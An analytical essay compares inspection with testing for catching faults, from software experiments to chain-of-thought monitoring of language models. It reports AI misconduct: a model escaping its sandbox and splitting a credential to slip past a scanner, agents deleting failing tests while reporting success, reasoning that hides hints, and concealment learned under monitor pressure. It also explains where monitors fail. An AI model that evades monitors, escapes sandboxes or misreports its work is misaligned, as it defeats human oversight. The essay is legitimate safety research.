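Inspecting Caruana's readable pneumonia model exposed the asthma rule, which no test on patients from the same hospitals could have done. We can't judge from one example how often inspection does better than testing. To find out, researchers have to try both on the same systems, and they have done so with ordinary computer programs, language models that solve math problems, AI agents and small neural networks.

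Almost all of these studies count faults found, such as bugs, unsound steps or episodes of cheating, rather than catastrophes avoided. Most of those faults would never have hurt anyone, and a method that finds more of them may still miss the most dangerous one. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about the risk of rare catastrophes.

### Reading code and running it

In 1987, Victor Basili and Richard Selby published an experiment in which 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students looked for faults in programs of a few hundred lines. Each person used three methods, one per program. In code reading, they worked out from the text what each part of the program did and compared that with what it was supposed to do. In functional testing, they ran the program on inputs chosen from its specification, including extreme values, without looking at the code. In structural testing,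 they looked at the code and chose inputs until every statement had run at least once.

According to the summary in *Defect Detection Efficiency A Combined Approach* (2014), the professionals found more faults by reading than by structural testing, and found them faster. Basili and Selby reported that reading had the same advantage over functional testing. In one group of students, reading and functional testing tied and both beat structural testing, while in another all three methods did about equally well. Reading may depend more on experience than testing does.

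Code reading found more interface faults, which are mistakes in how parts of a program work together, while functional testing found more control faults, in which the program takes the wrong branch. Basili and Selby asked people what share of the faults they thought they had found. Code readers gave the most accurate estimates and functional testers the least accurate. Accuracy matters here because someone who knows that many faults remain can delay the release.

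Some of the disasters described earlier involved interface faults. Ariane 5's main computer treated its guidance unit's diagnostic data as flight data, and Waymo's two school-bus features were dangerous only in combination. Reading may therefore be relatively good at finding a kind of fault that can cause catastrophes. But the programs in the experiment were tiny, so the advantage may not hold for systems with millions of lines of code.

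Later studies confirm that testing misses many defects. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) collects results on the share of a program's defects that each kind of testing found.

| Kind of testing | Lowest | Mean | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | 33% | 53% | 49% | 88% |
| Structural | 17% | 55% | 57% | 89% |

In 2006, Per Runeson and colleagues reviewed experiments and case studies and found no significant difference between inspection and testing for finding faults in code. Functional testers found about 1.2 to 2.5 defects an hour. The reviewers recommended inspection for requirements and designs, which exist before there is a program to run.

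Murray Wood and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment in 1997 and found that reading, functional testing and structural testing were about equally effective alone and consistently better in combination. Combining methods can help a lot when they find different faults. Suppose reading and testing each find 55% of the faults. If they find the same ones, using both still finds 55%. If they find faults independently, using both finds 1 − 0.45², or about 80%. Another method's value to someone who has already tested therefore depends on how many faults it finds that testing misses, and an experiment that only ranks the methods does not measure this.

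### Static analysis and formal proof

A static analyzer is a program that checks code without running it, for example by looking for places where the code uses a value that may not exist. It can examine branches that no test has reached, and it takes few resources to run. In 2018, Andrew Habib and Michael Pradel tried three widely used analyzers on 594 real bugs in Java programs. Together the analyzers found 27 of the bugs, or 4.5%. Most of the bugs they missed broke no general rule of programming. The code did something other than what its programmers intended, and the analyzers had no information about what that was.

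The comparison put static analysis at a disadvantage that is easy to miss. Every bug in the collection came with a test that failed because of it, so the collection could not include bugs that tests cannot reveal. The comparison shows that static analysis is a poor replacement for testing, but it provides much less evidence about what static analysis adds to testing.

A formal proof goes further and shows that code meets a written specification for every possible input. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported one of the largest in 2009, for seL4, the core of an operating system. Testing and ordinary use had revealed 16 bugs in its roughly 8,700 lines of code, and work on the proof revealed another 144. Most were simple slips, but many could have crashed the system or opened a security hole. The programmers had not tried to test the code exhaustively, so the gap exaggerates the advantage of proof.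 The proof took about 20 person-years, including time spent on tools that other projects could reuse.

Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah made a fairer comparison in 2011, although they had set out to study testing. They generated random programs to test compilers, which translate code into machine instructions and can introduce faults into a correct program by translating it wrongly. They found more than 325 bugs, including some in widely used compilers. One compiler, CompCert, came with a proof covering most of its translation steps. In six years of processor time, the tests found no wrong translations in the steps covered by the proof, though they did find a few errors in other parts of the compiler.

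This is the best evidence in software that a form of inspection can remove a whole class of faults, including rare ones. This kind of inspection works only where someone can write down what the program should do. A proof about Ariane 5's guidance software would have needed the new rocket's flight path, which the specification left out. Nobody can write a specification for most of what a language model does, so inspectors have to judge its steps another way.

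### Grading the steps or the answer

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun (2022) of Ought, a non-profit research group, argued in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* that developers should train AI by judging how it works instead of what results it gets. They pointed out that people already trust many things on this basis. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding it well. They could not launch a thousand telescopes and count the failures, but they did test the parts on the ground for years, so their confidence rested on test results as well as their understanding of the design.

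Stuhlmüller and Byun gave two reasons for supervising the process. For some tasks, such as predicting the effects of a policy over decades, results arrive too late to learn from. Any measure of results is also imperfect, so a capable enough system may find it easier to get a good score by tampering with the measure than by doing the job. They proposed breaking long tasks into short steps that people can understand and judge separately. They conceded that training a whole system on its results will nearly always improve any single measure, and that such systems had overtaken more structured ones in vision and language.

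Two well-known experiments compared the approaches on mathematics, where researchers can check both the steps and the answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), by Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, used primary-school word problems. The researchers measured how often a model's final answer was wrong and, when it was right, how often the solution contained at least one incorrect step. They reported the second rate separately because checking only the final answer misses those errors.

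A model trained only on whether its answers were right gave wrong final answers to about 24% of problems, compared with 22% for a model trained to imitate people's worked solutions. Checking the steps revealed a larger difference that the final answers didn't show. About 20% of the first model's right answers contained an incorrect step, compared with 11% of the second's.

The researchers then trained a second model to grade solutions and used it to choose among several attempts at each problem. Process supervision had less of an advantage here. A grader trained only on final answers reduced the rate of incorrect steps almost as much as one trained on people's marks for each step, apparently because it had learned to recognize sound steps itself. Across all methods, the lowest rates were 12.7% for wrong answers and 3.4% for incorrect steps behind right answers.

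Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) with a stronger model, harder problems and far more data. People marked about 800,000 solution steps as right, wrong or neutral. The researchers had a model write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems and tested three ways of picking one. They also tried the graders on recent science and math exams, which were unlike the training problems.

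| How the solution was picked | Competition problems solved | Exam questions solved |
|---|---|---|
| Grader trained on steps | 78.2% | 72.9% |
| Grader trained on final answers | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Most common answer | 69.6% | 61.3% |

The step grader performed clearly better, and its lead was larger on the unfamiliar exams. One likely reason is that a grader trained on final answers learns to treat solutions as good even when they reached the right answer by luck or through errors that canceled out. The step marks were expensive, while checking final answers by computer costs almost nothing. Lightman and colleagues showed that judging steps can raise the share of problems solved, which is a measure of average performance. Uesato and colleagues' measure, incorrect steps behind right answers, is closer to the hidden faults that matter for tail risk.

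Developers mostly chose to reward outcomes instead of individual reasoning steps. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, largely by rewarding right answers and code that passed tests, and other companies have widely used the same approach. DeepSeek's researchers listed step graders among their unsuccessful attempts. They found it hard to define a step and to decide whether an intermediate step was correct, and the model learned to exploit the grader's mistakes.

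Grading the reasoning came into use again for mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to check. For DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, the company trained a grader to judge whole proofs for rigor, because a right answer does not guarantee correct reasoning. The model reached gold-medal level on the problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Each approach has therefore worked better where its results were easier to check. That is little evidence about dangerous work by AI agents, where both the steps and the results can be hard to judge.

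### Reading an agent's chain of thought

A monitor can also read a model's reasoning steps without using them for training. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had one model watch another for cheating on programming tasks, such as making tests pass without writing working code. A monitor that read the chain of thought was much better at detecting cheating than one that saw only the model's actions.

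In December 2025, Guan and colleagues published a broader set of tests, which OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarizes. They define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict something of interest about an agent's behavior, such as whether it cheated or relied on a hint. The set has 13 evaluations of three types, covering 24 environments.

Intervention evaluations make a controlled change, such as adding a hint to a question, and test whether the monitor can tell from the chain of thought why the agent's behavior changed. Process evaluations use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a math problem that requires a certain theorem, and test whether the monitor can identify the steps the agent took. Outcome-property evaluations test whether the monitor can predict something researchers can reliably measure about the result, such as whether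 the agent cheated.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies Guan and colleagues' evaluations to a newer model. For each prompt in the intervention evaluations, the researchers took 30 responses with the change and 30 without it. A problem is useful only if the change affects the model, because otherwise the monitor has nothing to find. But picking the problems with the largest effects and scoring the monitor on the same responses would favor effects that chance exaggerated, so the researchers used some responses to select problems and others to calculate the score.

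The score multiplies two shares, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains:

score = sensitivity × specificity

Sensitivity is the share of cases flagged when the behavior is present, and specificity is the share not flagged when it is absent. The score is the product of the two. A monitor that flags everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so it scores 0. One that flags cases by coin toss scores 0.25, and one that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of case scores 0.81.

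A monitor with a high score can still be impractical for detecting rare behavior. Suppose one run in 10,000 contains a dangerous act, and the monitor with a score of 0.81 reads a million runs. It will catch 90 of the 100 dangerous runs and raise about 100,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,100 will be real. A person or another monitor then has to check the alarms.

Guan and colleagues found that, in almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final answers. Agents that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. Giving the monitor more time to think also helped, especially when it could read the chain of thought. Most of the leading reasoning models they tested were fairly easy to monitor, though monitoring was far from perfect.

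Monitors did very badly on Scruples, their weakest result, which tests for sycophancy, where a model bends its answer to please the user. This may be because sycophancy needs little deliberate planning, so a model could do it without writing anything that reveals it, but that is a guess. If it is right, monitors will be better at catching faults that take planning, such as a scheme to get around a security check, than faults that are more like habits.

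Monitoring has drawbacks beyond the need to run a second model. A smaller model that reasons for longer can often match a larger one that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor. But it uses more computing power for each answer and may be slightly less capable, a trade-off that OpenAI's researchers call a "monitorability tax". A less demanding option is to ask the agent a follow-up question, such as whether it did anything "sketchy", and read the chain of thought it writes before replying. This improved monitoring, especially when the agent had reasoned only briefly. Reading only the replies helped less, so the agents' reasoning revealed more than their replies did.

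All of these results compare two kinds of evidence about the same run, so they don't show how reading the reasoning compares with running more tests. To score a monitor on cheating, the researchers needed a reliable way to check the results for cheating, and a tester with such a check would hardly need a monitor. A monitor would be most useful in real work, where nobody has such a check, but that is also where it is hardest to know what the monitor missed. OpenAI adds that agents may recognize the evaluations as tests, and that as models misbehave less often, researchers will have fewer examples for measuring monitors.

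### What monitors have found in real use

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model that could work by itself for very long periods. The model had passed the company's usual tests, but OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that those tests had not captured. In one case, the model improved a method for training small language models. Its user had told it to post the results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to post them on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted the results on GitHub.

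In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked its first attempt after detecting a login credential in the model's code. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the code ran, so the scanner never encountered the whole credential. The model wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner. A check of single actions would have had trouble catching this, because each step could look harmless to a checker that didn't know the purpose connecting them.

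OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it. To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior than the old ones had, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. One miss was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on the machine it was using. The command timed out before it could run, so the low rating may be partly due to luck.

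This is good evidence that a model can pass its tests and still have serious faults, but weaker evidence that reading its reasoning helps to find them. Staff could see a public post on GitHub without reading any reasoning, and OpenAI does not say how many of the failures a monitor of actions alone would have caught. The company also turned the failures into new tests, and found that improving the model on those tests made it safer in use. Monitoring real use therefore improved the testing by revealing situations that testers had not imagined.

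By October 2026, OpenAI was using several layers of monitoring for its internal agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes that read the model's internal activity, then a model that reviews the agent's work, then automated investigation and finally a response by people. In such a design, the checks that need little compute or staff time can cover everything, and the more demanding ones only what those flag, which is one way to handle the problem of 100,000 false alarms.

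Outside OpenAI, the non-profit research lab Transluce has measured how often coding agents misbehave in ordinary work. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used language models to search 8,600 real sessions for agents overstating their success or weakening the review of their own work without permission. An episode counted as severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code straight into a product.

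Severe cases of each behavior turned up about 2% of the time in the public sessions and 0.1% of the time or less in Transluce's own sessions. The gap could come from different users, tasks or models, so neither rate describes coding agents in general.

In one session, a user asked an agent to convert a set of tests to a new system. The agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, but told the user, with a green tick, that it had converted the tests. The user would have learned of the removal from the reasoning or from a careful look at the changed files, but not from the report. Zhang doesn't say how many of the severe cases would have shown up in the code alone, so the study measures how common the faults are, but not whether inspection finds more of them than testing does.

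Results can also reveal faults that inspection misses. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) used language models to search ChatGPT conversations for signs that users had become upset or frustrated. Conversations with these signs were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for the model. The search uses the text of the conversation, not the model's reasoning, and can be done without a list of faults to look for.

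One user asked ChatGPT for a short program to delete selected data from a spreadsheet. The request was ambiguous, and ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows without making a backup. The user ran it and reported that all their data was gone. Sheahan notes that this fault would have been hard to detect without the user's complaint, since the code did what ChatGPT took the request to mean. A monitor checking the code against ChatGPT's reasoning would probably have approved it.

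OpenAI now uses both approaches. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits by people who try to provoke misbehavior, and explains where each falls short. None of the companies has published a count of the serious faults that each method found and the others missed. Such a count would answer the question much more directly.

### Estimating rare outputs from inside a model

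Monitors can detect a failure only after it has begun. The Alignment Research Center's attempts to estimate tail risk from a model's internals avoid that limit. Experiments compared its early methods directly with importance sampling, a form of testing, and importance sampling did better.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a model's next word would be a particular target. They used three very small language models and fed them random strings of a certain type, such as fragments of Python code. They chose targets with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To learn the true probabilities, they ran the models on about 4.3 billion random strings. They allowed each method only 65,536 runs of a model, too few for most of the targets to appear even once by chance.

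Two of the methods changed the input strings a word at a time to make the target more likely, then corrected for the resulting bias, as importance sampling requires. This is an efficient form of outcome testing, since the methods have to find strings that actually produce the target.

The other two methods use activations, the numbers that a model computes on its way to an answer. The better one relies on a trick that also works outside AI. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate what share of people can jump and touch a high ceiling, and measures the standing reach and jump height of 1,000 people, none of whom can do it. Pairing each person's reach with everyone's jump height gives a million imaginary people, some of whom may be able to touch the ceiling. The share who can is an accurate estimate if reach and jump height are independent, but it is too high if people with a long reach tend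 to jump less high.

Wu and Hilton split each set of activations in a similar way, into a part that pushes the model toward the target word and a part containing everything else. Pairing each first part with every second part from n samples gives n² combinations, so 65,536 samples yield about 4.3 billion. They then count how many combinations would have produced the target word.

To score an estimate q of a true probability p, they used

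loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The loss is zero when q equals p. It is about 6.7 when the estimate is ten times too low and about 1.4 when it is ten times too high, so the formula penalizes underestimating the risk more than overestimating it.

Both search methods beat the pairing method, which beat a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the model's scores. That simpler method did barely better than giving every target the same estimate. On the larger models, the better search method was the one that could account for how words interact.

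A search that finds no suitable string returns an estimate of zero, which the scoring formula cannot handle because it divides by the estimate. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of the other targets. A real tester would not know those probabilities, because they are what the tester is trying to estimate.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, dropped this adjustment and used a scoring formula that can handle zeros. They ran the methods on the same models and types of string. They also added a new method, which applies the multilevel splitting described earlier to activations instead of simulated drives, while keeping the activations close to those that ordinary inputs produce.

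For the rarest targets, the search methods often found nothing and returned zero. The ranking of the methods changed with the formula used to score them. When the formula penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method came first on two of the three models and tied with Wu and Hilton's pairing method on the third. When it penalized underestimates much more, the pairing method, which tends to overestimate, therefore beat the new one.

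Searching did better with an adjustment that a real tester could not make, and reading activations did better without it. The later result is more relevant to catastrophes, because an estimate of zero for something that will eventually happen is one of the worst results a safety test can give. But reading activations relies on a fitted description of normal activations, and some of its estimates were far too low where that description was poor.

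Wu and Hilton also gave a theoretical reason to expect searching to fail. A model could scramble its input with a secure code, so that every possible output is equally likely. Finding an input that leads to one particular output would take longer than the age of the universe, but anyone who knows how the code works could calculate that output's probability immediately. A dangerous behavior with a very specific trigger could pose the same problem for a tester.

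These experiments were much simpler than the case of an AI agent that deletes a database. The largest model had four layers, the inputs were random strings and the "failure" was a single word, which a company could filter out. The activation methods also examine only the last stage before the answer. They estimate the probability of a failure but don't identify its cause, so they wouldn't show an engineer what to fix.

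The Alignment Research Center has since had a clearer success. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method that uses a network's weights to work out, layer by layer, how the numbers inside will be distributed. It then calculates the average output from that, without running any inputs through the network. For wide networks of a simple kind, the method was substantially more efficient than random sampling, and Parulekar and Liu report that this included some rare events. But the networks were untrained, with random weights, so they contained no learned rule like the one about asthma for the method to find.

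## When does inspecting the reasoning fail or mislead?

Ariane 5's engineers examined the assumption that later led to the rocket's destruction and judged it safe. Inspecting a language model's reasoning has a further weakness, because the model writes the text that the inspector reads. A monitor that reads this text usually catches more misbehavior than one that sees only actions. But Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, argue that such monitoring depends on five conditions. The model has to need a written chain of thought for complex reasoning, people have to be able to read it, and it has to reflect how the model reached its decision. The monitor then has to catch harmful behavior, and reading the reasoning has to reveal more than watching the actions alone.

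### Reasons that the model leaves out

Researchers often test whether a chain of thought is complete by adding a misleading hint to an exam question, such as a remark that a professor favors option B when another option is right. If the model chooses B and its chain of thought doesn't include the remark, the chain of thought probably omits something that influenced the answer.

In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. In 10,506 cases, a model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young then searched both the chain of thought and the answer the user sees for words that would show the model had noticed the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

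| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought and answer | 32.4% |
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Reading only the answers would have revealed the hint in a third of these cases, and reading the reasoning as well would have revealed it in 88%. This is a good argument for reading the chain of thought, but in the other 12%, even reading everything the model wrote would not have revealed the hint.

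Models differed widely. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer in 19.6% of cases, while Step-3.5-Flash did so in 94.7%. The reasoning and the answer both omitted the hint in only 2.4% of cases where a professor's opinion had swayed the model, but in about 17% of cases where the hint was an answer that someone had obtained without permission.

Sometimes the model gave a false reason in place of the real one. On a question about diabetic patients with urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1 noted in its reasoning that high blood sugar helps bacteria grow, which supported option B, but the hint pointed to D. In its answer, the model defended D with an explanation about dilute urine that appeared nowhere in its reasoning. A user would have seen a plausible medical argument that didn't mention the hint.

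Young's percentages are approximate. The search words included "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can easily appear for other reasons in thousands of words of reasoning, and the search would miss a paraphrase of the hint. Some models would also have chosen the wrong answer without any hint. A model's reasoning can also mention a hint without stating that it decided the answer. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic looked for that kind of disclosure in 2025 and found it in well under 20% of cases, according to the summary in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026). Young reports that the choice of method alone can change such rates by up to 30 percentage points.

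A common reply is that hints are an unfair test, because a model that copies an answer doesn't need to reason. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 in which the reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes similar research in which answers depended more on the written reasoning when the problem took more computation. Researchers can test this dependence by inserting an error into the reasoning and checking whether the error affects what the model writes next, as *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) does.

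Even if the reply is right, it gives little reassurance about dangerous acts that take no planning, since an agent needs very little reasoning to delete a database. Inspection can also mislead when the reasoning is long, because models often keep writing well after they have settled on an answer.

### Checking the answer instead of the argument

Even if the chain of thought is complete, someone has to judge whether it is sound. Researchers who test monitors often give them the correct answer to help. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) examined whether this makes monitors better at checking an argument or just lets them check its conclusion.

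GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 79 hard physics questions in numbered steps, producing 237 solutions. Physicists looked for errors in 174 of them, and two language models debated possible errors in all 237. The study's lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. Of the solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but contained a false step. Those 24 matter most here because only the reasoning could reveal a problem.

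Eight language models, from the fairly weak Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, then acted as monitors. They read each solution both with and without the correct answer. When they had the answer, they were warned that a correct answer does not guarantee sound reasoning.

| Solutions | Flagged without the answer | Flagged with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer (83) | about 65% | about 95% |
| Right answer, false step (24) | 52% | 44% |
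| Sound (130) | 35% | 24% |

Having the correct answer raised the monitors' balanced accuracy from 64% to 80%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty solutions flagged and the share of sound ones passed, so guessing scores 50%. Nearly all the extra errors the monitors caught were in solutions with a wrong answer. They did slightly worse on the 24 faulty solutions with a right answer, though the drop could be due to chance with so few solutions. A rule that ignored the reasoning and flagged every wrong answer would have scored 89% but caught none of those 24.

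The 52% detection rate overstates how well the monitors distinguished flawed solutions from sound ones, because they also flagged 35% of the sound ones. Among solutions with a right answer, 16% contained a false step. Among those that a typical monitor passed without seeing the answer, about 12% would still contain one, so passing this inspection was weak evidence that the reasoning was sound.

The average includes some poor monitors, one of which flagged almost everything. Without being given the answer, the best monitor, Fable 5, flagged 73% of all faulty solutions and only 4% of sound ones, so choosing a stronger monitor helped a great deal.

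Inspecting the reasoning did not protect against a wrong answer key. For 82 of the solutions with wrong answers, Yeadon and colleagues gave seven of the monitors the solution's own wrong answer as the correct one. The monitors flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had earlier identified the exact step where the reasoning first went wrong, but it passed the solution in 98 of those cases when given the false answer.

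Conversely, when the researchers gave monitors a false answer alongside a sound solution, flags rose by 58 points. In 83% of the new flags, the monitors reported a nonexistent error in the middle of the reasoning. Wrong answer keys are a practical problem, because 16 of the 99 exam questions the researchers examined closely had a faulty reference answer.

A monitor meant to stop an agent before it acts must judge the reasoning before seeing the conclusion. When the monitors read one step at a time, with later steps hidden, they missed 42% of faulty solutions, compared with 38% when they read the whole solution. They also had more chances to raise a false alarm, because they made a decision at every step.

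Most of the 24 errors were harmless. The model corrected eight of them or abandoned the line of thought that contained them, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation slips that did not affect the result. Only two undermined the argument for the answer. One was in a question about whether fitting a mute to a violin raises or lowers its resonance frequency. The model correctly answered that the frequency goes down, but its reason was that the amplitude falls, which is a different quantity. The frequency goes down because the mute adds weight. The monitors caught these two errors 88% of the time without the answer and 56% with it, but two solutions are far too few to generalize from.

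The study also covered only ordinary mistakes, not deliberate concealment. It is strong evidence that giving monitors the answer makes them seem better at checking reasoning than they are, but it does not measure how well they would catch a dangerous act.

### Rewarding reasoning that looks good

Developers can also train a model in ways that make its chain of thought less reliable as evidence of its behavior. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If the grader reads the chain of thought and marks down attempts in which the model writes that it is cheating, the model can raise its score by cheating less or by writing about it less. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that a model trained this way can keep cheating while its reasoning reveals less.

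In an invented example, a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 runs, and its reasoning always mentions the cheating. A monitor catches 90 of these runs. After training, the model cheats in 80 runs, but its reasoning mentions the cheating in only 8, and the monitor catches about 7. The 92% fall in flags greatly overstates the improvement, because cheating has fallen by only 20% and undetected cases have risen from 10 to about 73.

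For this reason, OpenAI's policy is not to train directly on the chain of thought of its leading models. In 2026, it disclosed that it had done so by accident. It had built a system to detect the problem, searched earlier training runs and found graders that could see the reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. OpenAI shared a draft of its findings with outside researchers, who assessed them in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. According to the review, Anthropic had made the same mistake in 8% of training episodes for three of its models.

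OpenAI found little sign of harm. Access to the reasoning had no measurable effect on the grader's scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. The company also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant, another affected model, and got the same monitorability, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, it deliberately graded the reasoning, mostly on more samples than the accident had affected, and the properties it measured did not change substantially.

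Redwood Research mostly agreed, and its reviewer wrote that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had caused. The remaining concern was about a change in the model's reasoning that these tests could easily miss. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, or about 15 in a million of all attempts, and the grader penalized the model only in those cases. The model might learn to stop mentioning the wish while the rest of its reasoning, and therefore its monitorability score, stayed the same.

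The reviewer guessed there was about a 3% chance that the accident had suppressed something of this kind. Even if it had, a monitor would probably notice if the model started reasoning about a damaging act, but developers would lose an early warning that the model had dangerous aims. A monitorability score is an average, so it is poor at detecting the loss of a rare but important sentence.

Avoiding this one mistake might not be enough to keep the reasoning informative. Developers train some models partly on the outputs of earlier models, which can pass on their habits. Rewarding good-looking answers can also change how a model reasons, even if no grader sees the reasoning. The reviewer thought either effect could easily matter more than the accident did.

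### How well models control what they write

A model that wanted to mislead a monitor would have to control its own chain of thought, and until recently models were bad at this. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, describes a test with over 13,000 tasks, each pairing a problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase letters. The 13 models tested followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Models often noted that they were not following the instruction but still did not correct this.

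This was reassuring at the time, particularly because control got worse with longer reasoning and more training. But OpenAI did not know why control was low or whether it would stay low, and said it would track the measure in future models.

Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a very different result. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so the researchers compared chains of thought of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words).

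| Model | Chains of thought that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Astra's control increased over the course of training. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not grade the reasoning to any significant extent this time, and is still looking for the cause. Astra can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning, which weakens the argument that models have to reveal what they are doing on hard tasks.

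A model that can control its reasoning may not use that control to deceive. But Astra was also harder to monitor than Sol in tests that gave it no incentive to hide anything. Its chain of thought tended to be shorter and was sometimes empty, and it often left out evidence that the monitor needed. Most of the gap closed when Astra wrote more, but some remained on two sets of tests, one of which concerned destructive actions.

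Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, though some of that improvement came from quirks of the tests. OpenAI expects many highly destructive actions to be obvious even without the reasoning. The reasoning matters more for detecting subtle misbehavior, such as deliberately doing poor work, which can look like an honest mistake.

Astra also seems to behave better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior. OpenAI released it partly because of such results. But the flags include only misbehavior that a monitor detected, so Astra could have received fewer partly because it is harder to monitor. OpenAI is therefore relying more on Astra's good average behavior, while inspecting its reasoning reveals less about its rare failures.

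Other companies have reported smaller changes. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic found slightly more control in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in an earlier version. Google DeepMind found no increase in Gemini 4 Argon after adjusting for length, but called the model's monitorability "more challenging compared to past models". The companies use different tests, so nobody can rank their models from these reports.

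### Training for monitorability

If training can make reasoning less informative, it might also make it more so. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for reasoning that helps to predict its answer. For each question, the model makes several attempts. The method then asks how likely each answer is after its own chain of thought, compared with its average likelihood after all the chains of thought for that question:

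reward = [log P(answer | its own reasoning) − log(average P(answer | each reasoning))] / length of answer

Suppose there are four attempts, and a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after the reasoning from its own attempt and 0.2 after the reasoning from each of the other three. The average is 0.35, so the reward is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the answer is equally likely after all four, the reward is zero because the reasoning doesn't help predict which answer will follow.

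No monitor takes part in the training, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool. The researchers concentrated the training on the less informative chains of thought, because a good average could hide a few that reveal nothing. They also penalized the model for changing the answer it draws from a given piece of reasoning, to discourage it from inventing a private code.

Researchers tried the method on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made less informative. One had learned to write shorter reasoning. On science questions, the method recovered 56% of that model's lost monitorability while keeping 80% of the savings in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the lost monitorability.

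The other two models had learned to conceal misbehavior. One wrote code that passed the visible tests but did not solve the problem, and the other denied known product defects to customers.

| | Misbehavior before | Caught before | Misbehavior after | Caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 86.3% | 1.4% | 26.6% | 37.4% |
| Customer-support model | 55.6% | 39.5% | 24.5% | 93.1% |

Multiplying the two rates gives the rate of misbehavior that nobody would have noticed. This fell from about 85% to 17% of the coding model's attempts, and from about 34% to 2% of the customer-support model's conversations about faulty products.

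Anwar and colleagues also trained undamaged models. On three collections of harmful requests, the training made monitors 3 to 11 percentage points more accurate at predicting from the reasoning whether a response would be unsafe, but the best balanced accuracy was only about 75%.

This is encouraging, but the models were much weaker than Astra, and the researchers had created the worst problems themselves. They say they have not yet shown that the method works on concealment that arises naturally in stronger agents, or that its benefits last through further training. The results do show that training can make reasoning uninformative, and developers may be able to change this.

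### A monitor's own average

A monitor's success rate can hide a weak spot, just as a driver's or a doctor's can. In *A False Average*, Shiromani and Richter (2026) studied 1,095 cases in which coding agents had cheated on a task. The agent's actions alone revealed the cheating in about 77% of cases, but in the other 23% a monitor needed the agent's reasoning to recognize it.

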